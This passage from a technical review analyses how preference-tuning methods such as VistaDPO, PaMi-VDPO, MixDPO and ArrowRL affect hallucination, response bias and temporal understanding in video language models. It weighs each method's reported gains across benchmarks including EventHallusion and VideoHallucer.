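Free descriptions don't depend on a tendency to answer "yes" or "no", and VistaDPO improves them only slightly. With it, Video-LLaVA describes 14.9% of rare events correctly, up from 8.3%, and PLLaVA describes 23.6%, compared with GPT-4o's 34.9% in 2024. Video-LLaVA's gain is about seven more correct descriptions out of some 110, which could be due to chance. But all four description scores rise with VistaDPO, which makes a small real improvement more likely.

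Relative gains make these changes look larger. Huang and colleagues list PLLaVA's improvement on mixed descriptions as 100%, an increase from 6 to 12 correct descriptions out of 193.

In their table, all four of Hound-DPO's description scores on EventHallusion are above the base models', although they write that it made descriptions less accurate. On a separate captioning test, Hound-DPO did lower Video-LLaVA's rating for temporal understanding from 2.5 to 2.0. The table has no description scores for the misleading group, so it is unclear whether the tuned models also invent fewer events when they describe ordinary clips.

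### Response bias and discrimination on VideoHallucer

VideoHallucer pairs each basic question, whose correct answer is yes, with a hallucinated one, whose correct answer is no. This makes it better suited to separating response bias from discrimination, the ability to tell true statements about a clip from false ones.

Adding the two scores and subtracting 100 gives a simple measure of discrimination. A model that answers every question correctly gets 100, and one that always says "yes" or always says "no" gets $100 + 0 - 100 = 0$.

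A fixed shift towards "no" can still change this sum if the evidence comes in degrees. A standard alternative from signal detection theory is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(b) - \Phi^{-1}(1-h)$$

where $b$ is the share of basic questions answered correctly, $h$ is the share of hallucinated ones, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It measures how far apart true and false statements are for the model, in units of the spread in its evidence. If the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of statement, $d'$ does not depend on how readily the model says "yes".

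For response bias, *EmotionHallucer* (2025), a benchmark about emotions, uses the excess of "yes" answers over the correct share. The last three columns below follow from the published scores:

| Model | Basic | Hallucinated | Sum minus 100 | $d'$ | Excess of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1 | 20.3 | 15.4 | 0.82 | +37.4 |
| with Hound-DPO | 83.4 | 43.0 | 26.4 | 0.79 | +20.2 |
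| with VistaDPO | 98.2 | 64.4 | 62.6 | 2.47 | +16.9 |
| PLLaVA | 75.1 | 55.5 | 30.6 | 0.82 | +9.8 |
| with Hound-DPO | 69.3 | 58.1 | 27.4 | 0.71 | +5.6 |
| with VistaDPO | 82.5 | 72.1 | 54.6 | 1.52 | +5.2 |

Hound-DPO more than doubled Video-LLaVA's score on hallucinated questions, from 20.3% to 43.0%. $d'$ hardly changes, so the whole gain could come from the model answering "yes" less often, although the simple sum suggests that some of it is better discrimination. For PLLaVA, both the simple sum and $d'$ fall slightly, so its small gain on hallucinated questions is fully offset by its loss on basic ones.

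PLLaVA's extra errors on basic questions are failures to confirm things that the clip shows, but VideoHallucer's paired score counts them the same as hallucinations.

Response bias alone can't explain VistaDPO's results. It raised both models' scores on both kinds of question, and a shift towards "yes" or "no" would have lowered one of those scores. Video-LLaVA is still biased towards "yes", however, and about 95% of its errors after VistaDPO are false confirmations.

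VistaDPO's figures for Video-LLaVA are inconsistent. If the model gets 98.2% of the basic questions and 64.4% of the hallucinated ones right, it must get at least $98.2 + 64.4 - 100 = 62.6\%$ of the pairs right, but Huang and colleagues report 54.3%. Averaging over categories would not cause this as long as all the scores use the same weights, so at least one score is wrong or comes from a different calculation. PLLaVA's scores are consistent. If 54.3% is correct, the basic and hallucinated scores minus 100 can total at most 54.3, which is still more than three times the base model's 15.4.

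### How much comes from the training data

VistaDPO changes both the loss and the training questions. Huang and colleagues separate the two on VideoHallucer by training Video-LLaVA on VistaDPO's questions with ordinary DPO:

| Training | Basic | Hallucinated | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Hound-DPO | 83.4 | 43.0 | 26.4 |
| Ordinary DPO on VistaDPO's questions | 95.4 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
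| VistaDPO without the clip level | 97.8 | 62.3 | 60.1 |
| VistaDPO without the object level | 98.1 | 62.0 | 60.1 |
| VistaDPO | 98.2 | 64.4 | 62.6 |

Ordinary DPO on the new questions accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over the base model. Comparing answers alone can therefore help a lot if the rejected answers are well chosen, despite the risk that the model learns from the text. The clip and object levels each add about two points on hallucinated questions, but gains of that size could be due to chance in a test with 976 pairs. All results in this table except Hound-DPO's and the base model's have the same inconsistency between single and paired scores, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

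Some of the videos used in the new questions may also be in the test, which could be another reason the questions help. The questions come from the validation sets of 14 datasets, including ActivityNet-QA, and VideoHallucer's temporal questions use ActivityNet clips. Comparing the video identifiers would show whether any videos are in both sets. EventHallusion's clips are less likely to overlap with the training set because Zhang and colleagues collected them by hand.

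Huang and colleagues also reversed the clips in VideoHallucer's temporal part and adjusted the answers. Video-LLaVA and its Hound-DPO version lost much of their accuracy on all three types of question, while the VistaDPO version lost little. One type asks which of two events lasts longer, and reversing a clip does not change the answer. The lower accuracy on these questions suggests that reversed clips are harder to follow in general, so VistaDPO's advantage may reflect robustness to unusual footage as well as better handling of event order.

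### Everyday questions as a rough comparison

Neither benchmark has a proper set of prior-consistent items, but Huang and colleagues also tested the models on four sets of general video questions. These use mostly everyday footage, on which the prior is usually right.

Hound-DPO raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy by 9 to 13 points on three of the four sets and lowered it by 4 points on ActivityNet-QA. The model's descriptions of rare events improved by only 1.5 points, which is consistent with preference tuning helping mainly where the expected answer is right. VistaDPO showed a similar imbalance, raising accuracy by 10 to 26 points across the four sets and improving its descriptions of rare events by 6.6 points.

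The comparison is only suggestive, because a short answer is easier to get right than a full description of an odd event, and a different judge may be stricter. Three of the four question sets also come from datasets that supplied VistaDPO's training questions. The fourth, TGIF-QA, is where Video-LLaVA gained the most, from 48.4% to 74.1%, so this overlap is unlikely to explain all of the gains.

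### How far these results carry

Both base models are old. They use versions of Vicuna, a language model from 2023, and *Tarsier2* shows how differently newer models can start out:

| Model | Rare, yes/no | Mixed, yes/no | Misleading, yes/no | Rare, description | Mixed, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.1 | 94.3 | 57.4 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 61.4 | 48.7 | 96.0 | 27.5 | 32.6 |
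| Tarsier-7B | 43.9 | 82.4 | 79.4 | 35.8 | 29.5 |
| Tarsier2-7B | 60.5 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 54.6 | 53.1 |

LLaVA-Video-7B already rejects 96% of the misleading events, so it has little room for the kind of gain that makes up most of VistaDPO's improvement. Qwen2-VL-7B still has plenty of room. The 2025 experiments show that preference tuning can greatly shift response bias and can also improve discrimination in weak models. They don't establish how much it would help a strong model recognise rare events.

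Tarsier2-7B is also preference-tuned, but it performs much better. It describes more than half of the rare events correctly, which shows that a model of this size can. Its developers tuned it on 20,000 pairs, each with the model's own description of a clip as the chosen answer and its description of an altered version of the clip as the rejected one. They trained all the parameters, including those of the vision encoder.

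DPO doesn't account for the whole difference between Tarsier-7B and Tarsier2-7B, however. Moving the older model to a Qwen base raised its average over EventHallusion's two tasks from 56.3% to 62.1%, about a third of the way to Tarsier2-7B's 74.0%. Tarsier2-7B also had further pre-training and fine-tuning before DPO.

More recent scores for preference-tuned models combine the three groups. In *VADER*, Xing, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that LLaVA-Video-7B scored 63.6% on EventHallusion, 63.3% after TPO and 68.0% after RRPO. Out of 409 questions, TPO lowered the number of correct answers by one and RRPO raised it by 18. Their own training-free method reached 72.6%. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* covers newer base models such as Qwen3-VL-8B, but not preference tuning. Tong and colleagues score normal and surreal clips separately,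 but the remedies they tested, some of which improved perception but weakened common sense, did not include preference tuning.

According to the group scores in *Tarsier2*, LLaVA-Video-7B got only about four misleading questions wrong, so most of RRPO's 18 extra correct answers probably came from the rare and mixed groups. Gains on rare clips may mean that RRPO made the model better at recognising unusual events, but on mixed clips, answering "yes" more often would be enough to produce them.

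## Training on altered clips

When preference tuning compares two answers about the same clip, a model can often learn from the wording alone which answer is better. Several newer methods keep the answer fixed and compare clips instead. For example, if the original clip shows a woman pushing a bicycle, training makes the answer "She is pushing it" more likely for that clip than for an altered one in which she rides it.

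### Why text alone cannot lower the loss

Let $V^+$ be the true clip, $V^-$ the altered one, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. The clip-preference loss is the DPO loss with two clips in place of two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(V^+) - \beta\log\rho(V^-)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(V) = \frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid V, Q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid V, Q)}$$

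As in ordinary DPO, the loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69. The table follows one pair with $\beta = 0.7$:

| | Probability of the answer, true clip | Probability of the answer, altered clip | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Favours the answer more for both clips | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Ignores the video | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Uses the video more | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

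A model that learns only that "pushing" is a good answer might double its probability for both the true clip and the altered one, so the two ratios cancel and the loss doesn't change. A model that stops using the video does worse because it loses the base model's preference for the true clip. Its loss falls only on pairs where the base model favours the wrong clip, and its average loss can't drop below 0.69 as long as the base model favours the true clip on average.

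This protection depends on the answer staying the same, but the answer changes in VistaDPO's printed equation. A model can also lower the loss by using any visible difference between the clips. For example, if altered clips jump or flicker, it can learn to make every answer less likely when it detects a jump. As in ordinary DPO, the loss can fall even while the right answer becomes less likely.

MixDPO, which Poppi and colleagues used to train models on CounterVid, combines a loss on pairs of clips with an ordinary loss on pairs of answers, weighted equally. About 70% of the pairs compare clips and 30% compare answers. The answer pairs also limit what a model can learn from text alone, because the rejected answer usually describes another clip made from the same frame. "He tips the bowl" is the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected one in others. If the two cases are equally common,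 a model that favours this answer regardless of the clip loses at least as much when the answer is rejected as it gains when the answer is chosen.

### Altered clips that still fit the answer

An easy way to get altered clips is to process existing ones. *PaMi-VDPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with about 10,000 ordinary training examples. The methods were reversing clips, shuffling them, cropping them, changing the frame rate, and replacing them with another segment of the same video or with a different video. Reversing clips raised the model's average score on VideoHallucer by 1.0 point, and replacing them with another segment of the same video raised it by 3.5.

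Reversing a clip often fails to create a mismatch because the answer is still right. If the question is what colour the bicycle is, "red" is correct whichever way the clip plays. The loss still pushes the model to give "red" a lower probability for the reversed clip. A model that correctly gives "red" the same probability for both clips has a loss of 0.69 and can lower it only by responding to something irrelevant. Ding and colleagues call such a clip falsely rejected, meaning it is a false negative that training wrongly treats as a mismatch.

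Another segment of the same video is more likely to make the answer wrong, whatever the question is about. But it may also show different objects or a different room, so the larger gain doesn't prove that the model learned to follow events. VideoHallucer's average is also a poor measure of what a model learns from reversed clips, because only one of the benchmark's five parts is about time. A gain of five points on that part and none elsewhere would raise the average by only one point.

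Another experiment supports the false-rejection explanation. Ding and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick 3,000 questions that depend on time, such as those about direction or sequence, and drew another 3,000 at random. They trained one model on each set, with shuffled clips as the rejected ones. The model trained on temporal questions hallucinated less and kept its general accuracy, while the one trained on random questions lost general accuracy and had a less stable loss.

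Their full method, PaMi-VDPO, avoids sorting the questions. It uses two altered clips for each example, normally a shuffled clip and another segment of the same video, and gives more weight to the one that changes the model's output more. In the loss, a weighted sum replaces the term for the single altered clip:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \log\rho(V_i^-), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}}$$

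Here $d_i$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities for altered clip $i$ differ from those for the true clip. With natural logarithms it lies between 0 and 0.69, so with two clips each weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and even a falsely rejected clip keeps at least a third of the weight. Most of the gain over using one clip seems to come from adding the second clip, not from the weighting. One altered clip raised the VideoHallucer score by 2.6 points, two equally weighted clips by 4.6, and two clips with the method's own weights by 5.3.

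The weights also work poorly when the model ignores the order of frames. Its output hardly changes when the clip is shuffled, so the method treats the shuffled clip as a probable false rejection and gives less weight to an example that could teach the model about order.

ArrowRL, the reinforcement learning method of Xue and colleagues, faces a similar problem. For each training question the model writes eight answers to the forward clip and one to the reversed clip. An answer $o$ earns the reward

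$$r = \mathrm{sim}(o, o^{\star}) + 0.5\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(o, \tilde o)\big)$$

where $o^{\star}$ is the target answer, $\tilde o$ is the model's answer to the reversed clip, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, which a language model judges for free answers. Suppose two answers have similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 to the target, and 0.2 and 0.8 to the reversed answer. Their rewards are 1.2 and 0.8. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

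To avoid penalising questions that don't depend on direction, the method drops the second term when the reversed answer is already close to the target. This raised the average AoTBench score from 58.3% with the term always on to 60.7%. The base model scored 56.2%. But the method can also drop the term when the model has made an order error. For example, if the target is "installing a light bulb" and the model says "installing" for both directions, the reversed answer matches the target.

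Some training data can compensate for this. RTime has captions for both directions, so a reversed clip can serve as a training clip with "removing" as its target. A model that outputs "installing" for both versions misses the target on the reversed clip, and the term still applies as long as the judge rates the two actions as different enough.

### Gains on the order of events

Generated counterfactuals avoid most false rejections, because each clip shows a different action or sequence. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on CounterVid, on held-out items and on VidHalluc's sequence task:

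| Training | Full ordering | Order, yes/no | Order, free answer | Action, yes/no | VidHalluc, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 57.8 | 70.3 | 78.2 | 82.7 |
| Answer pairs alone | 37.1 | 67.4 | 72.2 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| MixDPO | 43.8 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 90.5 |

Answer pairs alone account for about three-quarters of the gain in full ordering and two-thirds of the gain on yes/no questions about order. The clip comparison adds 5 to 7 points on these two tasks and almost nothing on actions. These results fit Poppi and colleagues' conclusion that clip pairs matter most for order.

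Some of the improvement in full ordering may come from learning the answer format, which is a list of numbers. The full-ordering score rose by 27 points, while the score for describing the order freely rose by only 2. A model that had become much better at perceiving order should have improved at both. The 15-point gain on yes/no questions is harder to explain this way, though a change in response bias could contribute.

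VidHalluc only partly tests whether training on CounterVid transfers, because both join short clips and ask for their order, although VidHalluc's clips are real and CounterVid's are generated. MixDPO's score of 90.5% is about level with the human score of 90.2%. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained much less with MixDPO, rising from 78.5% to 80.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning took it to 81.5%. VidPair-Halluc would be a stricter test because its continuous stories come from a different pipeline. Huang and colleagues, who developed it, noted in June 2026 that researchers had hardly explored how well models do when both training and evaluation use video pairs.

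ArrowRL's gains vary a great deal between base models. Each cell shows the score before and after training:

| Base model | Playback direction, ReverseFilm | TempCompass | TVBench | Vinoground, video | Vinoground, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 50.0 → 54.2 | 69.6 → 70.7 | 48.9 → 49.9 | 29.0 → 31.2 | 14.8 → 17.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.0 → 69.1 | 72.3 → 74.8 | 48.6 → 51.5 | 31.6 → 33.6 | 14.4 → 20.0 |
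| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0 → 51.4 | 73.8 → 75.5 | 54.7 → 56.2 | 31.4 → 42.4 | 16.4 → 27.2 |

The training examples on playback direction come from UCF101, so Qwen2-VL's 19-point gain on ReverseFilm shows that the skill can carry over to other footage. Qwen2.5-VL answered only two more of the 144 ReverseFilm questions correctly after training. On TempCompass and TVBench, which are further from the training tasks, all three models gained between 1 and 3 points.

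Qwen2.5-VL gained 11 points on Vinoground's video score. Xue and colleagues copied Vinoground's two-clip format for their playback questions, so the model may have benefited from practice with the format. But Qwen2-VL had the same practice and gained only 2 points, so practice with the format doesn't fully explain the larger gain.

Wu and colleagues compared ArrowRL with their subtraction method, SEASON, which needs no training. In its full form, it subtracts the answers to both the noisy and the blended versions of the clip. For each word, it gives more weight to the version that more strongly changes how the model's attention is spread over the frames. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with eight frames:

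| Test | No change | ArrowRL | SEASON |
|---|---|---|---|
| VidHalluc, sequence | 59.0 | 57.8 | 77.7 |
| VideoHallucer, temporal part | 46.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| TVBench | 46.7 | 49.4 | 47.7 |
| TempCompass | 72.9 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| EventHallusion, yes/no | 63.3 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| MVBench | 61.8 | 59.8 | 62.3 |

Much of SEASON's 20-point lead on VidHalluc may come from naming both actions more often, so its lead in judging order is probably smaller. ArrowRL leads on VideoHallucer's temporal part and TVBench, where the model doesn't have to list the events itself. Wu and colleagues also chose SEASON's settings separately for each benchmark, from two options, which may raise its scores slightly. SEASON takes about 40% longer per answer on the sequence task, whereas ArrowRL takes about three days of training on six processors but doesn't slow the model down afterwards.

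The two papers' VidHalluc scores can't be combined because Qwen2.5-VL-7B starts at 82.7% in Poppi and colleagues' tests, which use up to 32 frames, and at 59.0% in Wu and colleagues' tests. That difference is three times the gain from MixDPO. More frames don't always improve accuracy. In Gong and colleagues' tests, another model, Video-R1, fell from 81.1% to 64.1% on one set of hallucination questions when the number of frames rose from 16 to 64.

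Lu and colleagues altered the text instead of the clip. They trained a model with DPO on 8,000 adversarial pairs of videos and captions to attribute details to the right event in a long video, and report a 27.7% reduction in the rate of such mix-ups. If that is a relative reduction from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ratio of about 9%, the new ratio is about 6.5%. Like the ratios of the untuned models, this figure is hard to interpret without the underlying accuracies. The training captions contain the same sort of swapped details as ELV-Halluc's test captions, so a lower ratio on that benchmark is little evidence that the model makes fewer order errors of other kinds.

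### Gains on unusual events

EventHallusion is a better test of transfer to unusual events, because none of these methods trained on its clips. Ding and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B in four ways on the same 10,000 examples. The last column is $d'$, the measure of discrimination, computed from the two VideoHallucer scores:

| Training | EventHallusion, yes/no | EventHallusion, description | VideoHallucer, basic | VideoHallucer, hallucinated | $d'$ |
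|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 33.2 | 84.1 | 60.8 | 1.27 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 30.7 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 1.32 |
| Ordinary DPO | 69.9 | 31.7 | 81.9 | 66.2 | 1.33 |
| One altered clip | 67.2 | 32.7 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 1.16 |
| PaMi-VDPO | 67.9 | 38.5 | 82.8 | 69.9 | 1.47 |

The model trained with ordinary DPO has the best yes/no score but describes slightly fewer events correctly than the base model. A stronger tendency to answer "no" could explain much of this, since it would help on EventHallusion's rare and misleading groups but not on descriptions. The VideoHallucer scores also fit this explanation, because after DPO the model rejects more false statements but confirms fewer true ones, and its $d'$ is about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

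Training with one altered clip makes this worse. It lowers the model's $d'$, although Ding and colleagues report a higher paired score. False rejections are a likely cause, because they train the model to reject correct answers. PaMi-VDPO does seem to improve discrimination, since it gains much more on hallucinated questions than it loses on basic ones.

PaMi-VDPO's most encouraging result is its 5.3-point gain in description score, or about 21 more correct descriptions out of 397. In one clip, a man sleeps on the floor of a gym. The DPO model described a stretching routine, while the PaMi-VDPO model described someone lying down and resting. PaMi-VDPO also raised the description score of another base model, LongVA-7B, from 22.2% to 34.8%, while ordinary DPO raised it to 25.9%. With a different set of training examples, however, PaMi-VDPO's lead over DPO on LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions shrank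 to about one point.

These averages include the 95 misleading clips, which show everyday events. All 21 extra descriptions could come from these clips, so showing a gain on rare events would require separate scores for each group.

The MixDPO results are weaker evidence that comparing clips helps here. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's EventHallusion average rose from 70.1% to 72.5% with MixDPO and to 72.7% with answer pairs alone. The 3B model's average rose from 59.4% to 64.4% with MixDPO and to 64.3% with answer pairs alone. Poppi and colleagues report only these averages, so the small gains could come from any of the three groups. One possible explanation is that CounterVid contains only plausible actions, so the training teaches a model to choose among ordinary actions rather than to accept an event that its prior makes very unlikely.

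DualityForge, the system behind *Taming Hallucinations*, trains on such unlikely events directly. It edits real videos by distorting the picture (its contrast, for instance), making an object vanish or change into another, or adding something that breaks common sense, such as an impossible movement. Because the system makes the edits itself, it can supply their details to a language model, which can then write accurate questions about events it might not have detected on its own.

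Training begins with ordinary fine-tuning on 104,000 questions about real and edited clips. The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs of a real clip and its edited version, where the same question has a different answer for each clip. Unlike the clip-preference loss, this stage also rewards the model for answering correctly about the edited clip.

On the system's own test of 600 pairs, training gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a relative improvement of 24.0%, which would raise a score of 50% to 62%. Some of that gain could come from editing artefacts, since a model could learn to pick the strange answer whenever it detects them. That shortcut wouldn't help on EventHallusion, which uses real footage. *Taming Hallucinations* reports a significant gain there too, which makes it more likely that the model learned something about the events themselves.

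### Accuracy on everyday clips

A method that makes a model more likely to report strange events could also make it report them when nothing strange happens. General video tests are a rough check for this, since they consist mostly of everyday footage.

Training LLaVA-OneVision using the clip-preference loss with one altered clip lowered its average over NExT-QA, Video-MME and TempCompass from 67.0% to 65.9%. PaMi-VDPO raised the average to 68.2%, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached 68.0%, so comparing clips added only 0.2 points on everyday footage.

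MixDPO barely changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's general scores, which rose from 61.4% to 61.5% on Video-MME and from 74.7% to 74.9% on NExT-QA's multiple-choice questions. It raised the model's score on TempCompass's caption matching by 4 points, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 3.4. ArrowRL lost 2 points on MVBench in Wu and colleagues' tests and scored almost the same on Video-MME. None of these papers reports prior-consistent and prior-violating items separately, so a stable average could hide a loss on the first and an equal gain on the second.

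DualityForge protects ordinary clips more deliberately. Half of each fine-tuning batch consists of real clips, and the reinforcement learning stage balances the influence of the two clips in a pair. Without that step, their influence depends on how often the model is right. Suppose each right answer earns 1 and each wrong answer 0, and a share $p$ of the answers to a clip are right. The standard method subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the average size of the training signal is

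$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The training signal from a clip is 1.0 if half of the model's answers about it are right and 0.6 if 90% or 10% are. A real clip that the model gets right half the time therefore influences training more than an edited version that it gets right 10% of the time. DualityForge rescales the signals so that both clips count equally. *Taming Hallucinations* also reports improvements on MVBench, TempCompass and TVBench. In Motamed and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, standard fine-tuning on plausible and implausible clips more than halved LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on real clips.
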